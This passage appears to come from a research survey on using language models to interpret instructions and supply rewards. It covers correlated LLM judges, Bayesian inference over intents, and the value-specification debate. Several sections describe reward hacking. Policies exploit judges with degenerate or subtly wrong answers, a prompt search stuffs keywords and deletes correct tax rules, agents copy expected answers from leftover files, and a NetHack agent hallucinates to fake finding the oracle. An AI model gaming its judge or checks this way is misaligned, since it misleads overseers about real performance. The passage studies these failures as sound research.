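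Seven people checked the revisions, and for the ones shown here most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. The first three revisions do change what the rule requires, though, because each turns a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. The carrot cake recipe may fail to oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it, so it clearly complies with the revised rule. A reply that politely avoids condemning torture when a user praises it might now comply too, and whoever wrote the original rule may have cared about such replies. He et al. say that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the rule still expresses what its author intended.

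### When judges agree

A bad rule can easily produce low entropy. "Put every loose sheet of paper in the bin" would get almost perfect agreement from any panel, because it leaves nothing to interpret. Entropy also doesn't show which verdict the judges agreed on.

Language models learn from much the same text and go through similar post-training, so they tend to make the same errors. This weakens the usual argument for trusting a panel, which assumes that its members make independent mistakes. If each of nine judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is named for the effect of correlated errors. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.44 reduces nine judges to about two.

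Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. When models that share so much still disagree about a rule, the rule is probably unclear, or at least hard to apply. When they agree, they may have understood the rule's author, or they may share a default. A shared default is decent evidence of what most people mean, but not of what this author means. For example, five models could all infer from articles on decluttering that old paper belongs in the bin, and a sixth making the same inference would not show whether this author wants it thrown away.

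### The case that current models already hold usable distributions

Much of the discouraging evidence is that models give one answer when asked for one. A system for specifying rewards can instead prompt the model for the possible readings of "clear the desk" and what each would mean for the papers, then use ordinary code to combine the results or to stop and ask the owner. It then matters little that the same model, in a chat, would have gone ahead without asking. Tang and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a simple program that counted possible answers chose better than a model following the same rule in its prompt.

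The trend in coverage also favours this view. GPT-4 struggled to write out two readings of a sentence in 2023, while GPT-5.5 lists in one attempt most of the answers it can supply. Household instructions also depend less on obscure facts than trivia questions do. The weights models give to different readings are not arbitrary either, because models are uncertain about many of the same texts and rulings that divide people. That would be surprising if each model had only a single reading.

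This argument is strong on coverage, and on use wherever a designer builds the extra steps. It is weaker on calibration, because the comparisons with people show that models are more uncertain in roughly the right places, but not that they are uncertain by the right amount. A direct test would collect instructions from many people, along with the context and a record of what each person wanted. A model would assign probabilities to the readings, and researchers would check whether readings given 20% turned out to be the intended ones a fifth of the time. None of the experiments above does this for instructions. For the robot, a 2% chance that the papers matter might justify using the bin, but a 20% chance almost certainly wouldn't, and a model that only ranks the drawer second gives the same ranking in both cases.

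## How agents exploit a language model's judgement

A judge's error rate depends on the answers it grades, and training changes those answers. Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts produces more of whatever was rewarded, including bad answers rewarded by mistake. One kind of mistakenly rewarded answer can grow from one in a thousand attempts during testing to most attempts by the end of training, even though the judge hasn't changed.

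### What a 1% error rate can hide

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability p, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If f = 1%, the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers. A policy that is right 16.6% of the time gives 166 right answers and 834 wrong ones in every 1,000. The judge accepts all 166 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, so about 5% of the rewards go to wrong answers. On harder problems, where the policy is right only 2% of the time, the judge accepts 20 right answers and about 10 wrong ones in every 1,000, so about 33% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

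The effect of a judge accepting 1% of wrong answers also depends on which ones it accepts. If the judge errs at random, every wrong answer has a 1% chance of a reward. A right answer then earns 100 times as much on average, so training still pushes the policy towards right answers. But suppose the judge always accepts one form of wrong answer, which makes up 1% of the wrong answers in the test. The measured error rate is the same, yet this form earns as much as a right answer. The policy may also learn this form much more easily, because one trick works on every problem, whereas each right answer has to be worked out separately.

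A judge for the desk task might pass any photograph in which no loose paper is visible. Papers rarely slip behind the desk in early attempts, so the judge looks accurate. A robot that trains on the judge's verdicts can learn to push papers behind the desk.

### Which error a policy finds first

Some language models that mark mathematics accept degenerate answers, which contain no solution at all. Testing the judge shows how often it accepts each kind, but a policy that never produces a given kind can't earn anything from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two measurements, both taken before training, into what they call exposure:

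exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of degenerate answer, and exposure is propensity multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts that kind. The policy gave 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of undeserved rewards in the first step is 256 times the exposure. If the policy gives one kind of degenerate answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of them, that kind earns about 5 undeserved rewards in the first step. A second kind, which the policy gives only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 0.7. Testing the judge alone would make the second kind look more dangerous.

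The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the judge's verdict was its only reward. A separate program checked whether answers were correct, but its results did not affect the reward. On its own, the policy gave degenerate answers of the 14 kinds studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added all 14 kinds to the examples in a short round of fine-tuning, where each kind replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting policies so that each kind appeared once at each rate. In total, about a quarter of the examples were degenerate.

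Lyu and colleagues then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. They counted a kind of answer as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points, as a share of all test outputs, at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them and the highest propensity in 2. The time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

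The researchers tested predictions they had recorded in advance in ten more runs. In six of these, they planted only two kinds of answer, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which kind the agent would exploit first in all six. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one kind of answer, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in three.

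A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned to check mathematics had a measured accuracy of 97.9%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had an accuracy of 93.3%, and a policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The fine-tuned judge was worse on some degenerate answers, even though it was better on ordinary ones.

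All the exploitation happened on hard problems, in 12 of the 21 runs that used them with planted answers. None of the 12 runs on easy problems had any. The false-acceptance calculation suggests part of the reason, since the starting policy was right 16.6% of the time on the hard set and 76.1% on the easy one. The training method, GRPO, adds to the effect. It samples eight answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer therefore gets the weight

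√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When only one of eight answers is accepted, it has a weight of about 2.5, but when six are accepted, each has a weight of about 0.5. A degenerate answer may be the only one accepted on a hard problem, while on an easy problem several right answers are accepted along with it. In these runs, degenerate answers received about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones, on average. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

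Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a kind of answer that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it. The use of planted answers is a larger limitation, because none of the three runs without them showed any exploitation in 300 steps. The results therefore show which available flaw a small policy will use, but not how often policies come up with such flaws by themselves. Newer judges also seem harder to fool in this way. Of the two most recent models the researchers checked, one readily accepted a single kind of degenerate answer, and the other accepted no kind on more than 1.5% of problems.

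### Whether a stronger judge helps

A judge that rejects empty answers may still accept a plausible solution with a mistake in it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The judges had the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. Wang set each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then measured how many wrong ones passed. These are the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy on held-out problems was 33% before training:

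| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
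| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judges stayed frozen throughout, so the best one's false-positive rate nearly tripled only because the policy's wrong answers had changed. Many of these answers read like good solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one from the larger policy in which every step is right until the final sum, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Within each of the three families, the larger judge was harder to fool, though the difference within OLMo-2 was barely clear of chance. Judges of similar size also differed widely, with the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. Even the best judge produced no measurable improvement in the policy, and the average gain in accuracy never exceeded 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct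 answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so for that policy the judge was the obstacle. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, but its accuracy didn't collapse as it did under the weaker judges.

The problem would have been easy to miss in the training logs, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the policy's answers became correct more often for a while. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer that was already its most likely one, without solving more problems.

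It remains unclear whether the judge's own quality or its lead over the policy matters more. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled its 3-billion judge about 3.5 times faster than the 1.5-billion policy fooled its 7-billion judge, even though the 3-billion judge had the larger lead. This suggests that the lead is not decisive, but 12 pairings, with two to four runs each, are too few to separate the explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about equally well, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges. That case matters most if judges are to supervise advanced systems.

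A second judge from another model family would catch some of these errors. Wang gave the wrong answers to a Llama judge that had not been used in training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges sometimes did. We can infer little from this about what would happen if the policy were trained against both judges at once.

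### Tuning the judge, and gaming its score

Another remedy is to adjust the judge until it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a judge that rated software code from 1 to 5. Agreement was 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

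No policy exploited this judge. The gap is ordinary overfitting, since tuning improved the judge much more on the few tuning examples than elsewhere. The gap is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, because human engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories. A language model calibrated to those engineers labelled the rest, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Still, a team that checked its judge only on the tuning examples would have trusted it far too much as a source of reward.

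Wahi also reports cases in which a search did exploit the score, though without reinforcement learning. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another that reviewed contracts, and the system kept the highest-scoring version. The judge that compared the reviewer's explanations with human ones gave too much credit for certain keywords. The rewriting model exploited this by instructing the reviewer to open every explanation with a preamble full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer got no better at finding defects.

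In another case, a fault in the data pipeline had labelled some contracts that broke the rules as acceptable. When the reviewer correctly objected to a contract with missing tax clauses, the judge followed the faulty label and marked the reviewer down. The search then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions.

Some agents with file access also bypassed the task by copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier runs. On a set of 47 contract cases, one agent got a perfect score this way, but scored 68.1% when it had no access to the files. Across six sets of cases, all the runs that exploited the files got perfect scores, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

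### A shortcut in NetHack

*Motif*, a method by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), shows that an agent can rely on a language model's judgement to exploit a flaw that lies outside that judgement. They worked with NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and very sparse rewards. The game sometimes displays a short message, such as "The door opens."

The method has three phases. First, the language model Llama 2 compares pairs of these messages and chooses the one that suggests better play, or neither. Next, a small network learns to give each message a number that fits these choices, in much the same way as a preference model for chat answers. A reply of "neither" pushes the network towards equal numbers, so it treats a pair the model was unsure about like a pair the model found equally good. Finally, an agent plays the game and trains on

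α₁ × (reward learned from the language model) + α₂ × (the game's own reward)

where α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. The learned reward also shrinks when the same message keeps appearing, which stops the agent from opening one door forever.

Agents trained only on the language model's preferences reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters and lived longer, while the agents trained on the score rushed downwards into danger.

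The problem appeared in the hardest task, where the agent receives 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, although it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The success check tests only how nearby characters appear, so it marked the task complete.

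Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour when combined. The name may overstate the role of the combination, because the check for success was already faulty. An agent trained only on the game's reward probably failed to exploit the fault because it didn't survive long enough. Adding the language model's preferences to the reward trained the agent to survive, which gave it the chance to do so. When the researchers changed the check so that success didn't count during hallucination, the agent still succeeded, but less often.

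Rewording the language model's prompt also changed what the agent learned to do. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. A person comparing the two prompts would have had no reason to expect such different behaviour, so approving a prompt in advance gives limited assurance about how the resulting agent will behave.

### Which failures a distribution over readings could prevent

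Most of these cases are misjudgings, in which nobody doubted what the criterion meant.

| Case | Type of error | Would keeping several readings have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate answers in mathematics | Misjudging | No |
| Fluent solutions with a wrong result | Misjudging | No |
| Explanations stuffed with keywords | Misjudging | Probably not |
| Finding the oracle by hallucinating | Misjudging, by the game's code | No |
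| Copying the expected answers | Misreading, since the score left out honest work | Hardly, but removing the files did |
| Contracts with inverted labels | Misreading | Possibly |
| The tuned code judge | Unclear | Possibly |

"Is the final answer correct?" has one sensible reading. A system could give that reading a probability of 100% and still accept 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. What it lacks is doubt about its own verdict, especially on answers unlike those in its tests. (Penalties for uncertainty, which act on that doubt, are a subject for "Acting under uncertainty about what was meant: averaging, caution and asking", and "Scientist AI as a source of probabilities about what people want" covers training a guardrail together with the policy.)

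The oracle case is better described as the game's code wrongly judging the criterion "find the oracle" than as the designers writing down the wrong goal, because the players and the designers agreed on what finding the oracle meant. The second description would fit if the criterion were taken to be "stand near something that looks like the oracle", which the code judged correctly.

The inverted labels are a better argument for keeping several interpretations. Some reviewers wrote in a comment that a clause broke the rules but labelled it as compliant. A system that treated both the comment and the label as evidence of what the reviewer meant would have had reason to doubt the label before deleting correct rules.

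The code judge may also have misread its criterion in some instances. It gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had detected the relevant code but rated it differently from the engineers. A model asked for several readings of "robust code" could easily have included one that treats hidden errors as a serious fault. Similarly, in the desk example, a reward that kept the reading in which the papers matter would have made the bin less attractive, but it would not help with a judge that can't see behind the desk.

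### Does good moral judgement make values easier to specify?

The exploited judges had narrow jobs, but Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) led to a wider dispute about whether a language model could supply the standard for everything people care about. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long argued that it is hard to give a powerful system a goal that captures what people value. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wishes for their mother to be further from a burning building, and a genie moves her without keeping her safe. Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods. In both stories, the request is misread because the stated goal leaves out most of what the speaker wants.

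Barnett argues that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look easier than these researchers had suggested. They had thought it was hard to write a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He says GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and its successors could soon do so from images too. A program could therefore ask the model how good an outcome is and use the answer as the score. Barnett stresses that this takes more than understanding, since a model might understand human values and still lie or stay silent. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that anyone had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

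Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent system would of course predict what people approve of, because that is a fact about the world like any other, and that this had never been in doubt. He thought the difficulty was in making a system pursue those things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get exactly right. On this view, better prediction is progress on the easy part. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. He was talking about having a usable function at all, which the institute had earlier presented as a separate problem. For example, Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

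Soares replied that giving sensible answers to moral questions is a much weaker achievement than specifying a target that stays good when something powerful optimises for it. A system could construct outcomes that look good to the evaluator but aren't, and a record of ordinary approvals and disapprovals doesn't rule those out. Barnett responded that if ordinary people can identify what is worth pursuing, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that people can do this directly in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser, but allowed that careful people might do it indirectly.

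Others in the discussion argued over how much it helps that a short piece of code can call a model. One objection was that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short instruction and solves nothing. The reply was that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model built into the system could share the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning. That is an advantage for interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether the model's approval is safe to maximise.

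The experiments with judges support Soares on this last point, at least on a small scale. Their setup was roughly what Barnett's proposal would involve if an agent were trained on the model's answers. The policy was trained to win the approval of a judge that was fairly good at marking ordinary solutions, and it learned to do so without solving more problems. However, the experiments are weak evidence about moral judgement in large models, because the judges were small, gave quick verdicts and marked arithmetic. The larger judges were also usually harder to fool.

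Barnett has the better case on misreading. A year later, he restated his main claim in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what the user meant and seldom take a literal instruction to an absurd extreme. A present-day model asked to fill a cauldron is unlikely to flood the room. But a model that follows instructions well may still fail as a judge whose verdicts another agent is trying to maximise. To test this, researchers would need to train a capable policy against a strong judge on tasks that involve ordinary human concerns, and have people assess the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. If these people's approval kept rising along with the judge's during training, Soares's objection would be much weaker.

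## Inferring several possible intentions with a language model

To keep several readings of an instruction, a system first needs a list of them and a probability for each. A language model can propose the readings. It can also supply the prior P(t | c) for each intent and the likelihood P(u | t, c) of the person's words, which Bayes' rule combines into a probability for each reading.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which one model does all of this, though it scores a person's actions instead of their words. Most systems use the model for only part of the work and leave the rest to a planner, a trained network or the researchers.

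### Proposer, prior and likelihood

The most serious errors come from the list of candidates, because a reading missing from it keeps a probability of zero whatever evidence follows. Suppose the model lists only the bin and the drawer, but the desk's owner wants the papers on the dining table and sets out chairs and pens around it. Setting these out is improbable under both listed readings, say 0.02 under the bin and 0.01 under the drawer. If the two readings started equally likely, rescaling gives them probabilities of 67% and 33%, which looks like ordinary, moderate confidence. The low total before rescaling suggests that a reading might be missing, so a careful designer would keep a record of that total.

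Tests of goal inference often can't detect this failure. The prompt in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a list of goals, tells it that one of them is correct, and asks for scores that sum to 1. This tests how well the model weighs goals, but not whether it would have thought of the right one. (How many readings models can produce is covered in "Whether language models hold more than one reading of an instruction".)

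The prior can easily count the same information twice. If the prompt includes the instruction when the model estimates how likely the papers are to be rubbish, the estimate probably already reflects the instruction, and multiplying by the likelihood counts it again. Sampling can cause a similar error. Suppose the model proposes the bin in eight samples out of ten and the drawer in two. A system that keeps all ten samples and also weights each bin sample by a prior of 0.8 and each drawer sample by 0.2 gives the bin a probability of 6.4 / 6.8, or 94%, instead of the model's 80%.

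Small errors in the likelihood accumulate over several sentences. Suppose a sentence is 1.5 times as probable from someone whose papers are rubbish, but the model estimates 3 times. After five such sentences, the evidence should favour rubbish by about 8 to 1, but the system calculates 243 to 1. The wording of the candidate intentions also affects the likelihood. If the description of an intention contains the word "clear", a language model will tend to assign a higher probability to "Clear the desk", whatever the person wants.

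### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) shows how a robot can treat a specified reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. The paper's method instead has the robot infer which true rewards would have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment they are designing for.

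Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. For a path ξ, φ(ξ) lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where the average E runs over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β sets how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random and her choice carries no information, while at a high β she almost always picks one that works well. Multiplying by a prior P(w\*) and rescaling gives a posterior over what she wants.

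There is no lava in M̃, so the lava count in φ(ξ) is zero for every path, and the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Alice would therefore have been equally likely to write w̃ whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, so her not mentioning lava doesn't change the robot's prior beliefs about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, with training maps of dirt and grass and test maps that were 5% lava. Robots that combined the posterior with cautious planning mostly avoided the lava, while robots that took the stated reward literally often entered it. In a harder version, no sensor was labelled "lava" and the robot saw only 50 noisy numbers for each square. The method still worked well when the stated reward was a function of those raw numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into the known terrains, because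 it then had to fit a weighted sum of the raw numbers to behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which is harder.

The inference works only if the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a prior and a practical way to approximate the posterior, both of which are easy to get for a grid with four terrains.

The same idea applies to instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare the designer to a speaker. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. To go the other way, replace the stated reward with the instruction u, and the training environment with the situation m that the speaker had in mind:

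P(u | t, m) ∝ exp(β × V(t, u, m))

Here V is how good the result would be for someone with intent t if a helper acted on u in situation m. The desk's owner probably pictured a human helper, who would stack the papers and put them away. That result suits an owner whose papers matter and is nearly as good for one whose papers are rubbish, so the instruction hardly changes the probability of either intent. The bin is like the lava in that the owner probably didn't consider it when giving the instruction. Someone who never pictured a helper throwing papers away had no reason to forbid it, so the lack of a prohibition doesn't imply permission.

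The analogy is weakest at m. Alice's training environment is software that the robot can use in its calculations, whereas nobody records what a speaker was picturing. A language model could guess, but it might be wrong.

A longer history of instructions should help, but less than one might expect. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. Instructions given on different days could be combined in the same way. But an owner who thinks it too obvious to mention that papers should be kept will leave it out every time, so ten such instructions are barely more informative than one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors doesn't allow for systematic mistakes like this.

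### What a choice of words reveals

Lin and colleagues, whose flight-booking assistant takes "the JetBlue flight" as evidence that the airline matters, built their likelihood from two motives a speaker might have:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ is a list of eight weights on features such as airline and price. P_action describes a speaker who only wants the assistant to pick the right flight now, and P_reward describes one who wants to explain their preferences in general. The researchers set α to 0.5 throughout, weighting the two motives equally. They note that it can be hard to tell which motive is behind a message. Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention it only because it identifies the flight.

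To collect data, they paired crowdworkers in a booking game. One player saw a secret set of weights, each with five possible values, giving 390,625 possible preferences. The other player used the first player's messages to try to book the best of three flights. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to supply the two parts of the likelihood. They tested the resulting model on the 91 games in which the players had scored highest.

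The test was whether the inferred weights identified the best flight in new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time. Using only the general description in the words gave 57.8%, and using only the flight the words pointed to gave 52.8%. For comparison, knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest gives 60.2%. The words helped most in early rounds, since people mention their strongest preferences first. In later rounds, the choice of flight continued to add information about features people hadn't mentioned.

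The improvement from combining the two is small, and the test games were the ones in which people had communicated best. The prior was uniform, which was correct because the researchers assigned the preferences at random. The experiment therefore can't show whether a language model knows what real travellers tend to want, and Lin and colleagues leave a natural prior to future work. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also uses flights, with four features, and compares language models' beliefs about a user's hidden preferences with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant.

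### Words and actions together

People often speak while they are doing something, and their actions help to explain their words. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine both kinds of evidence in a system called CLIPS. In simplified form, the probability of a goal g is

P(g | actions, words) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) × P(words | g)

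For each possible goal, a planner works out how the person and the robot could reach it together. P(actions | g) is high if the person's moves fit that plan, with some allowance for mistakes. To evaluate the person's words, the system writes a few important steps from the plan as a formal command, such as "hand over key 2". A language model then gives the probability that someone would phrase this command as the sentence the person used. The prior P(g) is uniform, so the language model contributes only to the likelihood.

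In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three. The request fits all three, but the person has been walking towards a door on the way to the yellow gem, and only one of the keys helps them get there. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in a grid world with four gems as possible goals and 25 in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. They also asked 100 people to judge the grid-world problems.

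| Method | Probability given to the true goal, grid world | Probability given to the true goal, household | Correlation with people's goal judgements, grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | – |

Guessing among four gems scores 0.25 on average, so in the grid world the actions were nearly useless alone but very informative when combined with the words. A score of 1 was impossible because even an ideal observer could not be certain of the goal in some problems. The close match with people's judgements is perhaps the more important result, since it shows that CLIPS was uncertain about much the same problems as people were. The poor result for GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is out of date,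 and the model received only the last frame of each scene.

Two of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' design choices would matter for any such system. They used older base models, which have had no post-training, because these gave "more diffuse probabilities". A newer chat model might understand the sentence better but give worse likelihoods. The researchers also stopped the robot from treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that has stood still so far could infer that the person must have a goal that needs no help. Likewise, a robot that has left the papers alone for an hour has learned nothing from that about whether they matter.

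CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, and its designers expect this to fail when there are many more goals, plans and commands. The list of goals also always included the right one. The tests of how much the robot helped used a simulated person who planned the way CLIPS assumes, but real people are less orderly.

A language model can also guess intentions well without an explicit calculation. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a system called Tomcat, which prompts a language model with worked examples of reasoning, matched people at interpreting incomplete instructions on a task designed to test this. However, a good final guess doesn't show how probable the alternatives were.

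### Stay away from what?

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) let the language model propose the interpretations itself. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. A user guides the arm along a path and says "Stay away", without saying what to avoid. GPT-5 receives the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path passes over the laptop but the user's path avoids it, the model should write "Stay away from the laptop."

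A second model, GPT-4o, then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified command. Training penalises the learned reward for changing when any of the other numbers changes. This stops the reward from relying on incidental details of the demonstration, such as where the person stood.

The test of ambiguous commands used six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some commands left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). Over five rounds, the clarified commands included the right one 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half when the relation is. Clarification also raised the F1 score for choosing the relevant numbers from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for commands that were clear from the start. Reward models trained on clarified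 commands generalised better to new preferences, but Hwang and colleagues trained them on the most accurate of the five rounds. A real user's robot couldn't pick that round, because doing so requires knowing the right answers.

The model returned an average of only 1.12 candidates for each pair of command and demonstration, probably because the demonstration had resolved the ambiguity. Each preference in the test concerned a single object, so one candidate is the right number whenever the path makes that object clear.

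The error rate counts against this explanation. The prompt limited the model to one or two commands, so an average of 1.12 means that it gave two about 12% of the time. In 23.6% of cases, no command it gave was right. If every two-command answer was among those failures, about 13% of the single-command answers were wrong, and if none was, about 27% were. A well-calibrated model would have offered a second command more often.

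The demonstrations probably resolved most of the ambiguity, but the model also settled on one reading too early in a substantial minority of cases. The format encouraged this. The model had no way to give probabilities, and in the prompt's example of an answer with two commands, the demonstration avoids two objects, so the model could easily have taken a list of two to mean "both of these" rather than "one of these, I'm not sure which". A fairer test would ask for a probability for each object and relation. Counting how often the five rounds gave different answers to the same query would also provide a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

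### One sheet in a folder

The same kind of update works in the desk example. Suppose the robot has heard "Clear the desk before my guests arrive" and is still unsure what the owner meant when the owner picks up one loose sheet, puts it in a folder and leaves the room. The numbers below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation. The second column gives each reading's probability after the instruction, and the third gives the probability that an owner with that intent would file one sheet.

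| Reading | Before | Chance of filing one sheet | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The papers are rubbish | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 17.6% |
| The papers matter and should be kept in order | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70.6% |
| The guests need the papers on the dining table | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 11.8% |

The products add up to 0.17, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. After one small action, the robot's estimate of the papers has changed from "probably rubbish" to "probably important".

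But the list lacks an obvious reading, that the owner has just filed the only sheet worth keeping and the rest is rubbish. Suppose this reading had been there from the start, with 0.20 of the 0.60 probability assigned to rubbish, and that such an owner would file the sheet with probability 0.50. The products are then 0.02 for all rubbish, 0.10 for all but that sheet, 0.12 for papers that matter and 0.02 for the dining table. The chance that the remaining papers are rubbish is 0.12 / 0.26, or 46%, compared with 18% from the shorter list. Omitting this reading made the robot much too sure that the papers matter, and omitting a different one could cause the opposite error.

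With the fuller list, further evidence can help distinguish between the candidates. Suppose the owner comes back and files a second sheet. This has a probability of only 0.05 under the new reading and the same probabilities as before under the others. The probability of the reading in which the papers matter then rises from 46% to 83%.

A system could also ask the language model for new interpretations of a person's intent after each surprising action. This is sensible, but an interpretation invented to explain an action will fit that action well. The system therefore has to give it the prior it would have had before the action, and score it against all the earlier evidence too. Otherwise, the system will tend to favor the newest interpretation.

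### Distributions over goals and rewards in recent work

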